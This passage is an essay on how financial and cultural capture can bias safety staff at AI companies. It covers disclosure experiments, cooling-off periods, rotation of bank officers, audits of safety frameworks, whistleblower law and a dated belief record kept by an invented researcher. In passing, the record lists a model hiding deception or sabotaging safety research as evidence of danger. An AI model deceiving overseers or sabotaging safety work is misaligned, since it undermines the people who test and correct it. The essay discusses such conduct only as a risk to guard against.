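Refusing shares can also cost charities money. Suppose a recent recruit expects $4 million in Anthropic shares and would give away a quarter of them, which the company would match. Charities would receive $2 million. If she took $4 million in cash instead and gave away a quarter, they would receive $1 million, unless the company also matched cash gifts.

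Recusal means taking no part in a decision that one's own interests might influence. This is difficult at a company where most people own shares, and keeping safety staff out of release decisions would exclude the people who know most about the danger. Safety staff could instead present their test results and leave the decision to directors who own no shares. This would prevent a biased vote, but the results might still be biased.

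### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many people deal with a conflict of interest by declaring it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether this helps. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who knew more about the jar. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and only some of those advisers had to disclose this. The advisers who disclosed their conflict exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't allow for this enough, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the guessers'.

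For example, suppose an adviser would have said a $20 jar was worth $24, but says $28 after declaring her interest. A guesser who subtracts $2 because of the declaration guesses $26. He would have been closer if she had declared nothing and he had believed her estimate of $24.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) suggests two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Some advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect listeners to apply. Others feel freer to mislead because they have given a warning, and participants in a later study did judge biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

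Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment, advisers could profit by recommending the worse of two prize draws. Of the people who received this bad advice, 52 per cent followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81 per cent when the adviser did. People trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow the bad advice if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, chose in private or had time to think.

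Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. But Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A safety insider whose shares have biased her isn't lying, so her readers have little idea how much to discount what she says.

Disclosure seems to work better alongside a second opinion. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to advice from an adviser with a conflict of interest when they received independent advice at the same time, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict and the bias was obvious. An AI company could therefore publish an outsider's risk assessment next to its own and list both authors' financial interests.

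### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do for a new employer soon after leaving government. In the United States, federal employees above a salary threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency about its work for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, used this threshold to study how much officials value the chance of a job in industry. At 33 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just below the threshold. The researchers estimate that 49 per cent of staff there gave up about $6,400 in pay to stay below it.

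The restriction seemed to make officials tougher. The SEC, the stock market regulator, was exempt until 2014, and enforcement by its lawyers above the threshold increased after the exemption ended. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that SEC lawyers are tough because they want private jobs.

Longer restrictions might add little. In the researchers' economic model, extending the period to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient officials would halve leniency, but reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1 per cent. For each recruit lost, better detection would reduce leniency about three times as much as a longer restriction would. A government AI institute could improve detection by having a second tester re-examine some of the AI models that Nadia, the invented tester,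 had approved. But the institute might lose more recruits than the economic model predicts, because AI companies pay specialists so much.

Restrictions on later employment may also change who applies. In a study of American state legislatures summarised by the Cato Institute, such laws reduced the number of new candidates by 0.12 per district, from an average of 0.91. They deterred moderates more than people with extreme views, who probably cared less about a lucrative job afterwards. An AI institute with strict rules might similarly attract mostly people with firm opinions about AI.

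Officials who arrive from industry may need a different rule. According to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, SEC accountants were less likely to detect errors in a company's accounts if their former employer had audited those accounts. The bias appeared even when they had no financial interest in the outcome, and it faded over several years. Unlike most studies of officials' earlier careers, this one suggests that an institute should keep a new tester away from her former employer's models. The institute would lose her expertise on the models she knows best, and a one-year ban might be too short.

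### Rotation and outside advice

The best evidence on rotation comes from a large bank in Argentina, where loan officers rated the risk that each business would fail to repay. The bank usually moved officers to different borrowers after three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same businesses. Over the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less accurate. By the end of the second year, businesses with the best rating defaulted as often as those with the second-best rating. A year later, when officers expected to move, the default rates of the two groups differed by 28 percentage points.

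The ratings also improved among officers who stayed, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them. Admitting bad news about a long-standing borrower harmed an officer's career, but having a successor reveal it did two to four times as much harm. The officers had evidently known about problems they weren't reporting, so their silence reflected constraint rather than capture. Rotation might also weaken friendships with borrowers, but the study doesn't show that it corrects judgement distorted by friendship.

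The Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator also make senior supervisors of large banks change assignments every five years. In November 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consider the same for the case managers who oversee its examinations of large banks. Some examiners had said that case managers met informally with banks and changed findings without consulting the examiners. The FDIC disagreed with the recommendation, arguing that case managers were themselves a safeguard against the capture of examiners. GAO had interviewed staff about only a few banks, so its report is better evidence of a risk than of how well rotation works.

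An AI institute could rotate its testers between companies. At the Argentine bank, new officers' ratings predicted defaults as well as those of the officers they replaced, which weakens the usual objection that newcomers know less. AI models may take longer to understand than borrowers, though. An employee can't rotate away from her own company without resigning, but the company could give each model's next round of tests to a different team.

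Friends outside the company are a more practical check on an insider's beliefs. She could ask one who disagrees with the company to challenge her every few months, and a strong professional identity might make her more willing to listen. Nobody appears to have tested this on safety insiders. The closest evidence is Babcock and colleagues' finding that people made less biased guesses after listing the weaknesses in their own case. A friend could insist on such a list, though confidentiality might prevent her from including the most important evidence.

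### Audits of safety frameworks

An independent auditor could look for gradual decline in a safety framework by comparing every version with the first, listing all the changes, and asking whether the reason for each concerns the danger or the company's circumstances. The lists of changes that Anthropic and OpenAI published each left out at least one weakened commitment, so such an audit would be useful even if the auditor never judged whether a change was wise.

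Some of the necessary laws already exist. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large AI companies to publish their frameworks and explain material changes within 30 days. In September 2026, California also created systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that promised external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

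The accord is voluntary. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that audits should be mandatory and independent because companies can limit what they disclose voluntarily. Moore and colleagues found that auditors tend to favour the side they work for, so it also matters who chooses and pays them. A regulator could reduce this bias by assigning auditors and charging companies a standard fee.

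### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws protect people who still see a danger but fear the consequences of reporting it. Before SB 53, California already banned retaliation against employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. SB 53 adds protection for some reports of catastrophic danger, even where the company has broken no law. Employers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and give directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

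The new protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not qualify. It also doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a journalist. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a danger counts only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Even a protected employee may struggle to prove that her employer fired her for speaking up.

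A bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI company staff who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. Congress had still not passed the defence bill on 17 November (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

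Another federal bill could weaken California's protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft under negotiation in September would override state AI laws. The final wording would determine whether the bill overrides SB 53's rules for employers.

Protecting employees who speak up also achieves little if managers ignore them. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Those employees had raised their concerns, at least internally, but they needed someone with the power to delay a release to take them seriously.

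### A record written before the first day

An insider can take one precaution without waiting for her employer or Congress. Lena, an invented researcher, is about to join a frontier AI company. Before her first day she writes and dates a record of what she believes:

- **Estimates.** She sees a 12 per cent chance that AI will kill more than a million people by 2040. If her company paused for six months, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a less careful rival would take the lead. She would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a release causes a disaster.
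- **Evidence that would change them.** She would lower the 12 per cent to 8 if outside testers searched new models for hidden deception for a year and found none. She would raise it to 20 if a model sabotaged safety research outside a test.
- **Conditions for leaving.** She will leave if the company releases a model before finishing a test its policy requires, weakens that policy without announcing it, or stops staff from reporting serious dangers to the board or regulators.
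- **Outsiders.** Omar admires the company, and Ruth thinks Lena shouldn't join it. Neither owns AI shares or wants a job there.

Every January, Omar and Ruth ask Lena for new estimates before showing her the old ones, so that she can't just repeat them. After two years she puts the danger at 4 per cent instead of 12, but none of the evidence she listed in advance has appeared. She may have learned something she couldn't have foreseen, so the change doesn't prove capture. But Omar and Ruth can now ask her to explain it and check her reasons with an independent expert.

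The record could show that financial or cultural capture changed her estimates, but not which of the two did. If she now accepts a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, her values have changed, and test results alone are unlikely to explain that. If her estimate for the rival has risen to 80 per cent, her colleagues may have persuaded her that they are in a race. The conditions for leaving protect against the normalization of deviance, because Omar and Ruth can compare the company's conduct with the rules that applied when she joined.

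It would miss selection, since the company may have hired Lena because her conditions were easy to meet. It would also miss constraint if she gave Omar and Ruth her old figures to avoid an argument, or couldn't tell them about a confidential incident. If the company showed her only reassuring results, her new estimate could be a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. And if her friends had distorted her views before she joined, her starting point in the record would include their mistakes.

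Nobody appears to have tested such a record on safety insiders. The bargaining experiments offer some support for forming a view before joining a side, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Outsiders could make a similar comparison using what Carlsmith published before he joined Anthropic, but they would have no agreed list of conditions for leaving.

Lena should let Omar and Ruth decide whether the company has met a condition, because if she were captured, she might persuade herself that an unfinished test was close enough. But she shouldn't promise to resign automatically. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and a good researcher who resigned over that might do more harm than good. Lena could instead promise that within a month she will either resign or publish her reasons for staying.

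If she publishes the record before she has a job offer, companies might prefer applicants with weaker conditions. She could instead give dated copies to Omar and Ruth, and publish the record once she has signed her contract.
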